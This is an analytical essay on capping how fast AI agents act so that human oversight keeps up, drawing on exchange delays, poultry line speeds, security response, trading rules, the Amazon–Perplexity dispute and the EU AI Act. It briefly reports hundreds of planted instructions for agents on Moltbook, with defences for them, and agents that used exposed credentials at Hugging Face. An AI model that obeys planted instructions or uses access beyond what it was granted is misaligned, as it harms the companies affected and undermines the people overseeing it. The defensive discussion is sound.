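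None of these delays gives a person time to act. People take about a quarter of a second to react to a light, about 700 times IEX's delay, and a three-millisecond delay is also too short. The delays and batch auctions stop one machine from beating another by a tiny margin. Legal limits on order messages, another common control, restrict volume but still let machines compete on speed.

A marketplace for AI agents could use the same design with a much longer interval. Suppose it accepts bids for office furniture all day and chooses among them at 5pm. An agent that bids at 9:01am has no advantage over one that waits until 3pm for a manager's approval. The agents still compete on price and quality, but companies can keep their caps without losing sales to faster bidders.

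A long interval suits goods whose prices change slowly. In share trading, an offer that has to stand for a day could be badly out of date by the end. Research on shorter intervals gives no simple answer. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* reports Menkveld and Zoican's finding that a faster exchange lets traders update old offers sooner but leaves them less protected in other ways. The effect on trading costs depends on how often news arrives compared with ordinary orders.

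### Poultry lines and the people who inspect them

American law requires a federal inspector to examine every chicken carcass, so the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, limits how fast a slaughter line can run. These limits are closer to a cap for human oversight than any speed bump on an exchange is. *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), an FSIS proposal to raise the limits, describes their history.

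Under one older system, four inspectors shared a line of 140 birds a minute, which gave each of them 35 birds a minute, or 1.7 seconds a bird. A newer system, which FSIS introduced in 2014, has the company's own employees sort and trim the birds first. An inspector near the end of the line then checks birds that are more likely to pass. The times work out as follows:

| System | Birds per minute for each inspector | Time per bird |
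|---|---|---|
| Older system, four inspectors | 35 | 1.7 s |
| Newer system, current limit | 140 | 0.43 s |
| Newer system, proposed limit | 175 | 0.34 s |

The largest increase came from changing the inspector's task. A deployer that adds an automated check before human review makes the same trade-off, and its reviewers likewise depend on the quality of that check.

FSIS first proposed a cap of 175 birds a minute for the newer system. After public comments it settled on 140, because it wanted to see whether more plants could keep their processes under control. It let 20 plants from an earlier trial continue at up to 175. In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, asked FSIS to let plants run at any speed as long as they kept their processes under control. FSIS refused but began to consider waivers for speeds up to 175.

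To qualify, a plant needed a year's experience with the newer system, acceptable *Salmonella* results and a recent record of compliance. It then had to test regularly for bacteria and share the results. FSIS could withdraw the waiver if the plant no longer met the conditions. By 2024, plants with waivers from the ordinary limit produced 33% of the country's young chickens.

The industry's argument for a higher limit is partly about foreign competitors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026) reports that the council expects the change to make chicken cheaper, create jobs and help American companies match the faster speeds common abroad. An industry statement in The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, says the patchwork of rules has left companies uncertain and at a disadvantage globally. A national cap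 prevents American plants from undercutting one another by running faster, but it can't slow a plant in another country. The waivers weakened the cap even within the United States, because they gave some plants a higher limit than others.

On food safety, FSIS relies mainly on a peer-reviewed study it commissioned of 97 plants. In data from July 2018 to July 2019, the study found no significant increase in *Salmonella* or recorded violations at plants with waivers. This is evidence that a well-run plant can go faster safely. But plants with waivers had to have good records before they could speed up, and several ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute. The proposed rule would allow 175 at plants that have never met those conditions. FSIS considers the conditions unnecessary because inspectors can slow the line if a plant loses control of it.

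The evidence on worker injuries is disputed. A second study for FSIS found that 40% of workers reported work-related pain, but no more often at plants with faster lines. The risk of muscle and joint disorders depended more on how many pieces each worker handled per minute than on line speed, and faster plants had kept that number down by adding staff or dividing the work differently. FSIS concludes that limiting line speed doesn't prevent injuries. The researchers object that the proposal "fundamentally misunderstands and mischaracterizes" their study and its findings, according to Grist's *Trump's plan for ultra-fast meat processing would be a disaster for workers*. The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reports that the study also found 81% of the workers evaluated were at high risk of such disorders, and that a union official complained the department is ignoring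 its own research.

Both sides could accept that the load on each worker matters more than the speed of the whole line. But the proposal doesn't require plants to add workers as they speed up, and FSIS says it has no authority to require it. A company would make a similar mistake if it doubled its agents' cap because other companies had managed it, without checking how many reviewers those companies had hired.

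The proposal would also base the maximum line speed on how long an inspector needs to inspect a bird effectively. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) says the inspector in charge could order a slower speed whenever inspectors can't examine each bird adequately. This power to lower the rate on the spot is worth copying, but it depends on an inspector who has a third of a second per bird recognising that the pace is too fast and standing up to a company that loses money when the line slows. The New Lede reports that the department now has fewer staff to inspect plants.

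Rules for pigs went further. In 2019, FSIS removed a limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants in a newer inspection system and let them set their own speed, according to its *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026). A federal court restored the limit in 2021 because FSIS had asked for comments on worker safety and then failed to address them. The agency has now proposed removing it again.

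The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) opposes the poultry rule, as do more than 22,000 other comments, by the food workers' union's estimate. FSIS's middle estimate of the net benefit is $184 million a year, assuming that 58 plants speed up. The comment period closed on 20 April 2026. In August, Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions* still listed the rule as proposed and gave no date for a final version.

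The limit of 140 has lasted since 2014, although the industry has sought a higher one since at least 2017. It had the force of law and a purpose that people could check, because anyone can ask whether an inspector has time to look at each bird. Pressure from faster competitors still led first to exemptions and then to the proposal to change the limit.

### Attackers who do not wait

Computer security is a hard case for speed caps because attackers ignore them. In the two-firm game, an expected penalty above 1 keeps both firms within the cap, but penalties don't deter a criminal who expects never to be caught.

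Suppose an intruder's software takes over one computer in a company and the number of affected computers doubles every five minutes. The company's security agent notices at once and asks a person for permission to disconnect the first computer. If approval takes 20 minutes, the intruder has 16 computers by then. If the agent can disconnect the first computer within a minute without asking, the intruder probably has only one.

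The company should therefore approve some responses in advance. Disconnecting a computer, suspending a login or blocking a network address is usually easy to undo, so an agent can do these things at full speed and tell a person afterwards. Wiping a computer or deleting accounts can wait for approval once the computer is offline. The virus throttle similarly held connections back automatically and left the repairs to people.

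Fast defence is risky because an attacker who knows that the agent disconnects any suspicious computer can create false alarms until the company has shut down its own business. Limiting automatic responses reduces this risk. For example, a company with 1,000 computers might let the agent disconnect 20 before a person has to approve more. An intruder may spread to more than 20, so the company needs staff on call day and night who can respond before the agent reaches its limit. The company could also set a higher limit for office computers and a lower one for the machines that run its online shop.

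Agents that read outside material need protection that works before a person could review that material. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. One person could read them all, at about seven an hour, but an agent may obey a planted instruction seconds after it reads the post. Reid and colleagues recommend filtering such material and passing it through a separate agent that has no permission to act, so a successful trick can't lead directly to a harmful action.

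A speed cap on all AI agents could leave defenders worse off. If every company that sells access to AI models limited how fast its customers' agents could work, defenders would comply. Some attackers would use stolen accounts to multiply their allowance, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face with exposed credentials. Others would run a freely available model on their own computers, where no provider's limit applies. The limit would still slow less capable attackers, and it might expose some who open many accounts. But providers would need to let verified defenders work faster, and such exemptions have the problem seen on TSX Alpha, where exempt traders gained an advantage over the rest.

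The case for speed in defence covers only detecting and containing an attack, which is narrower than companies may claim. An agent that searches a company's own software for weaknesses can also work at full speed, because searching doesn't change the software. Installing a repair does, and a faulty repair can stop the company's systems just as an attack could. The need to respond quickly to attacks doesn't justify removing the cap when the same agent handles invoices.

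### Capping commitments and leaving analysis fast

Letting agents draft quickly while limiting what goes into use, as advised earlier, also helps a company compete with faster rivals. The agent can search and compare at full speed too. It waits for a person, or for its next rate-limit token, only before it commits the company to something, such as an order, a contract or a public price.

Suppose a company needs 200 laptops. Its agent compares 3,000 listings in two minutes and prepares a shortlist, and a manager spends 30 minutes checking it before placing the order. The purchase takes 32 minutes, while without an agent it might have taken two working days, about 30 times as long. A rival whose agent can buy without approval finishes in two minutes, but the extra half-hour matters only if the laptops sell out or the price rises in the meantime.

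In the two-firm game, a capped firm loses less business to a faster rival if the cap covers only commitments. If that loss falls from 2 to 0.5 while the loss from unreviewed mistakes stays at 1, both firms would keep their caps even without a penalty for dropping them. That won't happen in share trading, where firms compete to place orders first, but it could in purchasing, hiring or insurance, where customers and suppliers are used to waiting a few hours.

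The compromise has several weaknesses:

- Fast analysis can produce too many proposals. An agent that drafts 500 purchases an hour will swamp a reviewer who can examine 14. If the agent sends only its best 14, nobody sees the 486 it rejected, and its ranking becomes a decision that no person reviews.
- People can disagree about what counts as a commitment. A request for a quotation binds nobody, but a supplier may reserve stock because of it. An agent might also divide one large order into small ones that need no approval.
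- Analysis can do harm without committing the company to anything. Thousands of searches can overload a supplier's website, and they can tell the supplier how badly the company wants the goods.

A marketplace can also let agents commit quickly and give people time to cancel. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that a company can undo a deal in which another agent exploited its agent. They note that companies can recover this way only at human speed. For example, a marketplace could let either side cancel a deal worth more than €10,000 until 5pm the next day. Two agents could then agree in seconds, and neither company would lose the deal to a faster rival while a manager reads it.

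Cancellation shifts some of the burden to the other party. A buyer could reserve all of a seller's stock, wait for a better price and cancel, unless the marketplace charges a fee or limits cancellations. A deal is also harder to undo once the goods have been resold. If an agent resells the laptops within a minute and the new owner resells them too, one cancellation disrupts three deals. The marketplace could forbid resale until the cancellation period ends, but that would bring back some of the delay.

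Laws already slow commitments in some industries. Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, points out that procurement requirements in healthcare, food and financial services assume that a person authorized each transaction. Clemens wants regulators to update such rules because they could hold back purchasing by agents, and there is a good case for making clear who is liable when an agent orders the wrong item. But when a rule makes every buyer in an industry wait for a person, none of them loses business by waiting. If regulators accepted an agent's own records in place of human approval, each company would again have to decide whether to accept being slower than its competitors.

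## Who could enforce a cap

A company that is losing business to faster competitors can raise its own speed cap whenever it likes. For the cap to hold under that pressure, an outsider must be able to see how fast the agents work and cut them off. How much an outsider can see and do depends first on where the agents operate.

### One organisation, a shared framework and the open internet

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents in an interaction have in common:

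- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer whose agents process its claims can set their permissions, read their logs and stop them all, so it can enforce any cap it chooses.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept its rules. They may agree on the rules among themselves, or a platform such as an online marketplace may set them. Each organisation controls its own agents, and the shared framework controls what passes between them.
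- In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. An organisation can still cap its own agents, but it can limit a stranger's agent only where that agent uses its systems.

Suppose the insurer caps its 20 agents at a combined 420 actions an hour and joins an exchange with nine other insurers that do the same. Together, the ten companies' agents can take 4,200 actions an hour, and only the exchange can count them all. Each company's logs and monitoring stay within that company unless the members build a way to share them. Nobody knows the total number of actions that agents take on the open internet.

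A company can lose control of a system without noticing that the setting it operates in has changed. Reid and colleagues describe a service built for human customers, some of whom start sending their own agents, which the company doesn't govern. A person might type one message a minute, while an agent could send hundreds, so a company that had relied on its customers' slowness would now need a rate limit.

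Boundaries between organisations can also fall within a company. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as a separate organisation if it has its own governing authority. If the sales and purchasing departments each cap their own agents, someone with authority over both has to set their combined limit.

### Six possible enforcers

The main candidates for enforcing a cap differ in what they can see and in how much they would lose by slowing an agent down. The third row mentions an API, which is the interface through which other programs use a service.

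| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can cut off | What it gains or loses by enforcing | How an agent's owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Everything its agents do through its gateway | Any agent, tool or permission | Fewer losses from faults, but less output | Managers raise the cap, or staff use personal agents |
| Model provider | Requests to its models and the replies, but often not the results of an action | A customer's access to the model | Less misuse, but less paid usage | Switch providers, or run a freely available model |
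| Owner of a website or API | Requests to its own service | An account, a network address or a kind of request | Protection for the service, but possibly fewer sales | Use another service, or make the agent look like a person |
| Payment network | The amount, card and merchant for each payment | A payment, card or token | Less fraud, but fewer fees | Pay by another card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency |
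| Trading venue | Orders sent to it, and which member sent them | An order, a member or all trading on the venue | A more orderly market, but fewer fees | Trade on another venue |
| Regulator | What firms report and the records it demands, often after the event | Permission to operate, in fields that need a licence | Protection for the public, at the cost of staff and political conflict | Move to another country, or stay outside the legal definition |

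Only the deployer knows how many reviewers it has and how well they perform. Other possible enforcers can tell that an agent is fast, but not whether it is too fast for the people overseeing it. An outside enforcer would therefore have to set a rough upper limit or demand evidence from the deployer.

The deployer's control also has gaps. Reid and colleagues observe that people who run consumer agents such as OpenClaw approve their own use, without going through a company's risk and compliance staff. An employee frustrated by a cap of 21 actions an hour might use such an agent for work tasks without approval. A company that buys its agents from a supplier also needs a contract that specifies who may change the cap.

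A model provider sees the work of many customers at once, so it might spot a fault that affects all of them. But it counts calls to its model, which may reveal little about how many records an agent changes. It also earns money from each call, so a cap that halves a customer's usage roughly halves the income from that customer. A capped customer might also not lose much by leaving for an open model. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in *Agents of change* (2026) that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months.

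Website owners see only the requests an agent sends to their sites. An agent identifier would help them combine their request counts, but it would somewhat reduce privacy.

A payment network can refuse a purchase before any money moves, and an agent's owner can't easily replace a card that most shops accept. But the network has no influence over an agent that deletes records or sends emails. How strictly it polices payments will depend partly on who pays for mistakes, which Breeden lists among the unsettled questions about payments by agents. Banks have more reason to insist on velocity caps if they have to refund a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing than if the customer bears the loss.

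Whoever withdraws an agent's access must also apply the withdrawal to work already in progress. Reid and colleagues warn against checking permissions only when a task begins. With only that check, an agent six hours into an eight-hour task, working at 21 actions an hour, could take 42 more actions after its access was revoked. They also point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

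### Mandatory transaction delays

Reid and colleagues also propose mandatory transaction delays. A delay gives people time to cancel a transaction before it takes effect, but it doesn't reduce the number of transactions an agent can start. For a faulty agent, the number that go through is:

completed transactions = rate × (time to notice and stop − delay)

If the delay before an agent's actions take effect is longer than the time it takes to notice a fault and stop the agent, no faulty actions go through. Suppose an agent makes one faulty payment a minute and someone stops it after 20 minutes. Without a delay, 20 payments go through. With a 15-minute delay, five go through and the company can cancel the other 15. With a 30-minute delay, it can cancel all 20.

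The length of a delay has to match how closely people are watching. A 30-minute delay does almost nothing overnight if staff return after 14 hours. The delay also leaves reviewers with the same amount of work.

A marketplace operator can apply the same delay to everyone, so no company loses deals there by waiting. On the open internet, a bank or payment network could hold payments, but nobody could hold every kind of transaction. Unlike the cancellation periods described earlier, in which the parties have a deal at once and can undo it, a delay leaves the seller unsure whether the sale will go ahead, and the seller may have to reserve goods in the meantime. Urgent purchases, such as a part for a stopped production line, would need an exception, which some buyers would abuse.

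### Trading rules

Share trading already has legal controls on machines that act faster than people. The rules differ in whether they set a number themselves:

| Rule | What it requires | Number in the rule | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Automatic checks on orders before they reach the market | None; the broker chooses its limits | The broker |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Limits on messages and on repeated executions, among other controls | None; the trading firm chooses its limits | The trading firm |
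| India's rules for retail algorithms | Registration of algorithms above a threshold | 10 orders a second on each exchange | The customer's broker |
| China's rules for program trading | Extra reporting and closer supervision above a threshold | 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, for one account | The broker and the exchange |

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that have direct access to a market or give customers access to one. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these systems itself, because a customer in a hurry might switch them off. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, can inspect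 the broker and penalise it. In the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight Capital paid $12 million after faulty software had cost it about $460 million.

The European regulation comes closer to a speed cap for human oversight. It requires two limits that count activity:

1. A message limit restricts how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm's systems send to a market.
2. An execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run. At a number the firm has chosen, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

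Like the EU's limits on card payments without authentication, the throttle resets only when a person acts. But the provision doesn't specify what the staff member must check before turning the system back on, so a careless firm could treat the reset as just another permission prompt.

The same regulation requires alerts within five seconds and an emergency function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders. The firm assesses its own compliance each year, and the national regulator can ask for the details. Trading venues also limit how many orders each member sends per second. The EU law behind these rules requires each country to allow fines of at least €5 million for the most serious breaches by companies.

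Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and a case at Citigroup in London shows how they can fail. In May 2022, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it, and the bank had set no limit that would reject the whole order. Its controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

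The Indian and Chinese figures are thresholds for closer supervision, and a trader may exceed them after meeting the extra requirements. An Indian retail customer whose program sends more than ten orders a second has to register the algorithm with the exchange through a broker. Orders carry an identifier, so an exchange can switch off a particular algorithm. Even at the threshold, a program could send 36,000 orders an hour, far more than its owner could read.

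Of China's two thresholds, the daily one also catches slow programs. A program that sends 300 orders a second reaches it in 67 seconds, but one that spreads its orders over the four-hour trading day reaches it at only 1.4 a second. Accounts above either threshold may also pay higher fees. Exchanges can suspend trading by an account that disrupts the market. In February 2024, before these thresholds applied, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred the fund manager Ningbo Lingjun from trading for three days after it sold about 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute.

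A cap is easier to enforce in trading than in most other work that agents do. An investor can reach an exchange only through a member, the exchange records the time of every order, and both the member and the exchange need permission to operate. No comparable intermediary sees all the emails an agent sends or all the records it changes. Payment processors and large marketplaces are the closest equivalents.

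These rules limit losses and identify who is responsible, but none is meant to slow each trade enough for a person to review it. Those two aims would also be realistic for fast AI agents whose individual actions matter little.

### When the enforcer is also a competitor

An online shop has good reasons to limit agents, which can overload its servers, buy up scarce goods or misuse customers' accounts. But if the shop offers its own shopping agent, limiting other companies' agents also protects it from competition. A low cap can do this without a ban. If outside agents may view only five pages an hour, comparing 30 products takes six hours, and few customers will wait that long.

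Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in dispute over whether an outside agent may use Amazon's store at all. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots in the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

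Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Amazon could not easily enforce that decision because it had no simple way to recognise the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies software to a website. The string would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

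Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, even if the customers had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

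On appeal, the two companies disagreed about who was using Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that its machines never entered Amazon's systems. It said that Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser, where the Assistant helped the user, much as a browser fills in an address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers controlled where the Assistant went, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

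The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, agreed with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the order. It held that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", wrote that the appeals court appeared to agree with him.

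The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited it to the facts before it and left open whether other laws might make a company liable for its agent. Nor did the case end there:

- Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes its description of the tool as "uniquely reckless".
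- On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports.
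- On 1 December, a federal judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

Amazon had meanwhile blocked a second agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon told reporters Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personalised pages Amazon builds for them. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta said Muse can use a password without seeing it.

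Amazon makes a similar case against Comet. Its complaints, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, include privacy risks, a worse shopping experience and having to filter out automated page views before charging advertisers. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon had suffered no real harm. According to the headline for its April filing in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Perplexity argues that the bot ban aims to stifle AI rivals.

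Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping such agents out. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that more than 400 million customers used Amazon's own shopping assistant over the past year. American customers who shop through it spend 50% more per order than those who don't, although people who already buy more may be more likely to use it. Customers who send an outside agent may also see fewer of the advertisements Amazon sells. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents had not caused its weaker advertising results. They could still have a larger effect later.

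Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, whatever its other motives, because a site owner can't limit an agent it can't recognise. But if sites ban agents as soon as they identify themselves, developers have a good reason to disguise their agents, and then nobody can count them. A speed cap also wouldn't resolve most of Amazon's complaints, which would still apply if Muse browsed no faster than a person.

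In a fair bargain, agents would identify themselves and site owners would admit them at a published rate that also applied to the owner's own agent. An owner who wanted a stricter limit for outside agents would have to point to a difference in load, fraud or privacy. No court has imposed this arrangement on Amazon and Perplexity. It would force some owners to admit agents they would rather refuse, and Amazon could fairly object to that.

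The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also affects whose actions a website might count toward a limit. If the customer is the one using the site, a per-customer limit makes sense, though the site's owner would still need a shared cap on all traffic from the same product.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Laws written for AI deal with human oversight more directly but leave the rate open. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

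- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

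Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Article 14 will probably cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that answers questions about deliveries. A company can't avoid the Act just by moving abroad, because the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum number of actions per hour, but it could make some speeds hard to defend. Suppose a recruiter's agent rejects 200 applicants an hour and the one person overseeing it can examine 20. The recruiter would struggle to show that this person can interpret the output and override it when necessary. But a lawyer could answer that the article allows oversight of the system as a whole, through samples and alarms, and doesn't require a person to check every decision. No authority has had to settle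 the question, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

The Act also divides responsibility between the developer, which has to make oversight possible, and the deployer, which decides how many applications to process and how many people to employ. A developer could address this by building in an adjustable cap and stating the review load it had tested. The deployer would then have to justify exceeding that load. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that duties based on what developers disclose don't solve the problem of responsibility spread across many companies.

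National market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk systems, and the EU's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which many agents run. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to blur the line between these responsibilities and to slow intervention. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff, or that occasional checks suit systems that act continuously. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Whether the threat of a fine deters a company depends on its chance of being caught, as in the two-firm game.

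No law or bill appears to set a numerical speed cap for AI agents in general, although an obscure draft would be easy to miss. A single number would be hard to justify. A cap of 21 actions an hour may allow more refunds than one reviewer can check, but it would make a research agent useless if it applied to web searches. American regulators could set one line speed for a class of poultry plants because every chicken takes about the same time to inspect.

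Technical standards might fill part of the gap, since the Act relies on them to turn general duties into detailed ones. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. A regulator could require deployers in high-risk areas to justify their own rates with planted-fault tests, rather than choosing a rate itself. It could also follow India's approach and require registration above a certain pace, so that inspectors know where to look first.

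### The Bank of England's position

Financial regulators have begun to ask what should replace human approval of every action an agent takes. At a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift by the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

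Breeden said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed", but she didn't propose any. She also didn't suggest slowing agents down enough for people to follow them. Most of the activity she had in mind hadn't begun when she spoke. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and shoppers still usually make the final payment themselves.

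Her main concern about trading is that many agents might react to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. A cap on each firm's agents would not reliably prevent this. If agents at 500 firms each sent one sell order in the same minute, every firm would be well within any reasonable limit, and only someone who could see the whole market would notice that it had received 500 sell orders and perhaps no buy orders.

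The Bank is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to such herding. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank has not decided to introduce them. The simulations could also examine whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, such as keeping markets stable.

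A market-wide halt would give people time without requiring them to examine individual trades. But it would also stop firms whose agents were working properly. Traders who feared an imminent halt might rush to sell before it began, and those who could trade the same shares in another country might continue there. Breeden's call for cooperation between central banks, regulators and finance ministries addresses part of this problem. She warned that the effects of new AI capabilities can spread across borders through technology that firms share.
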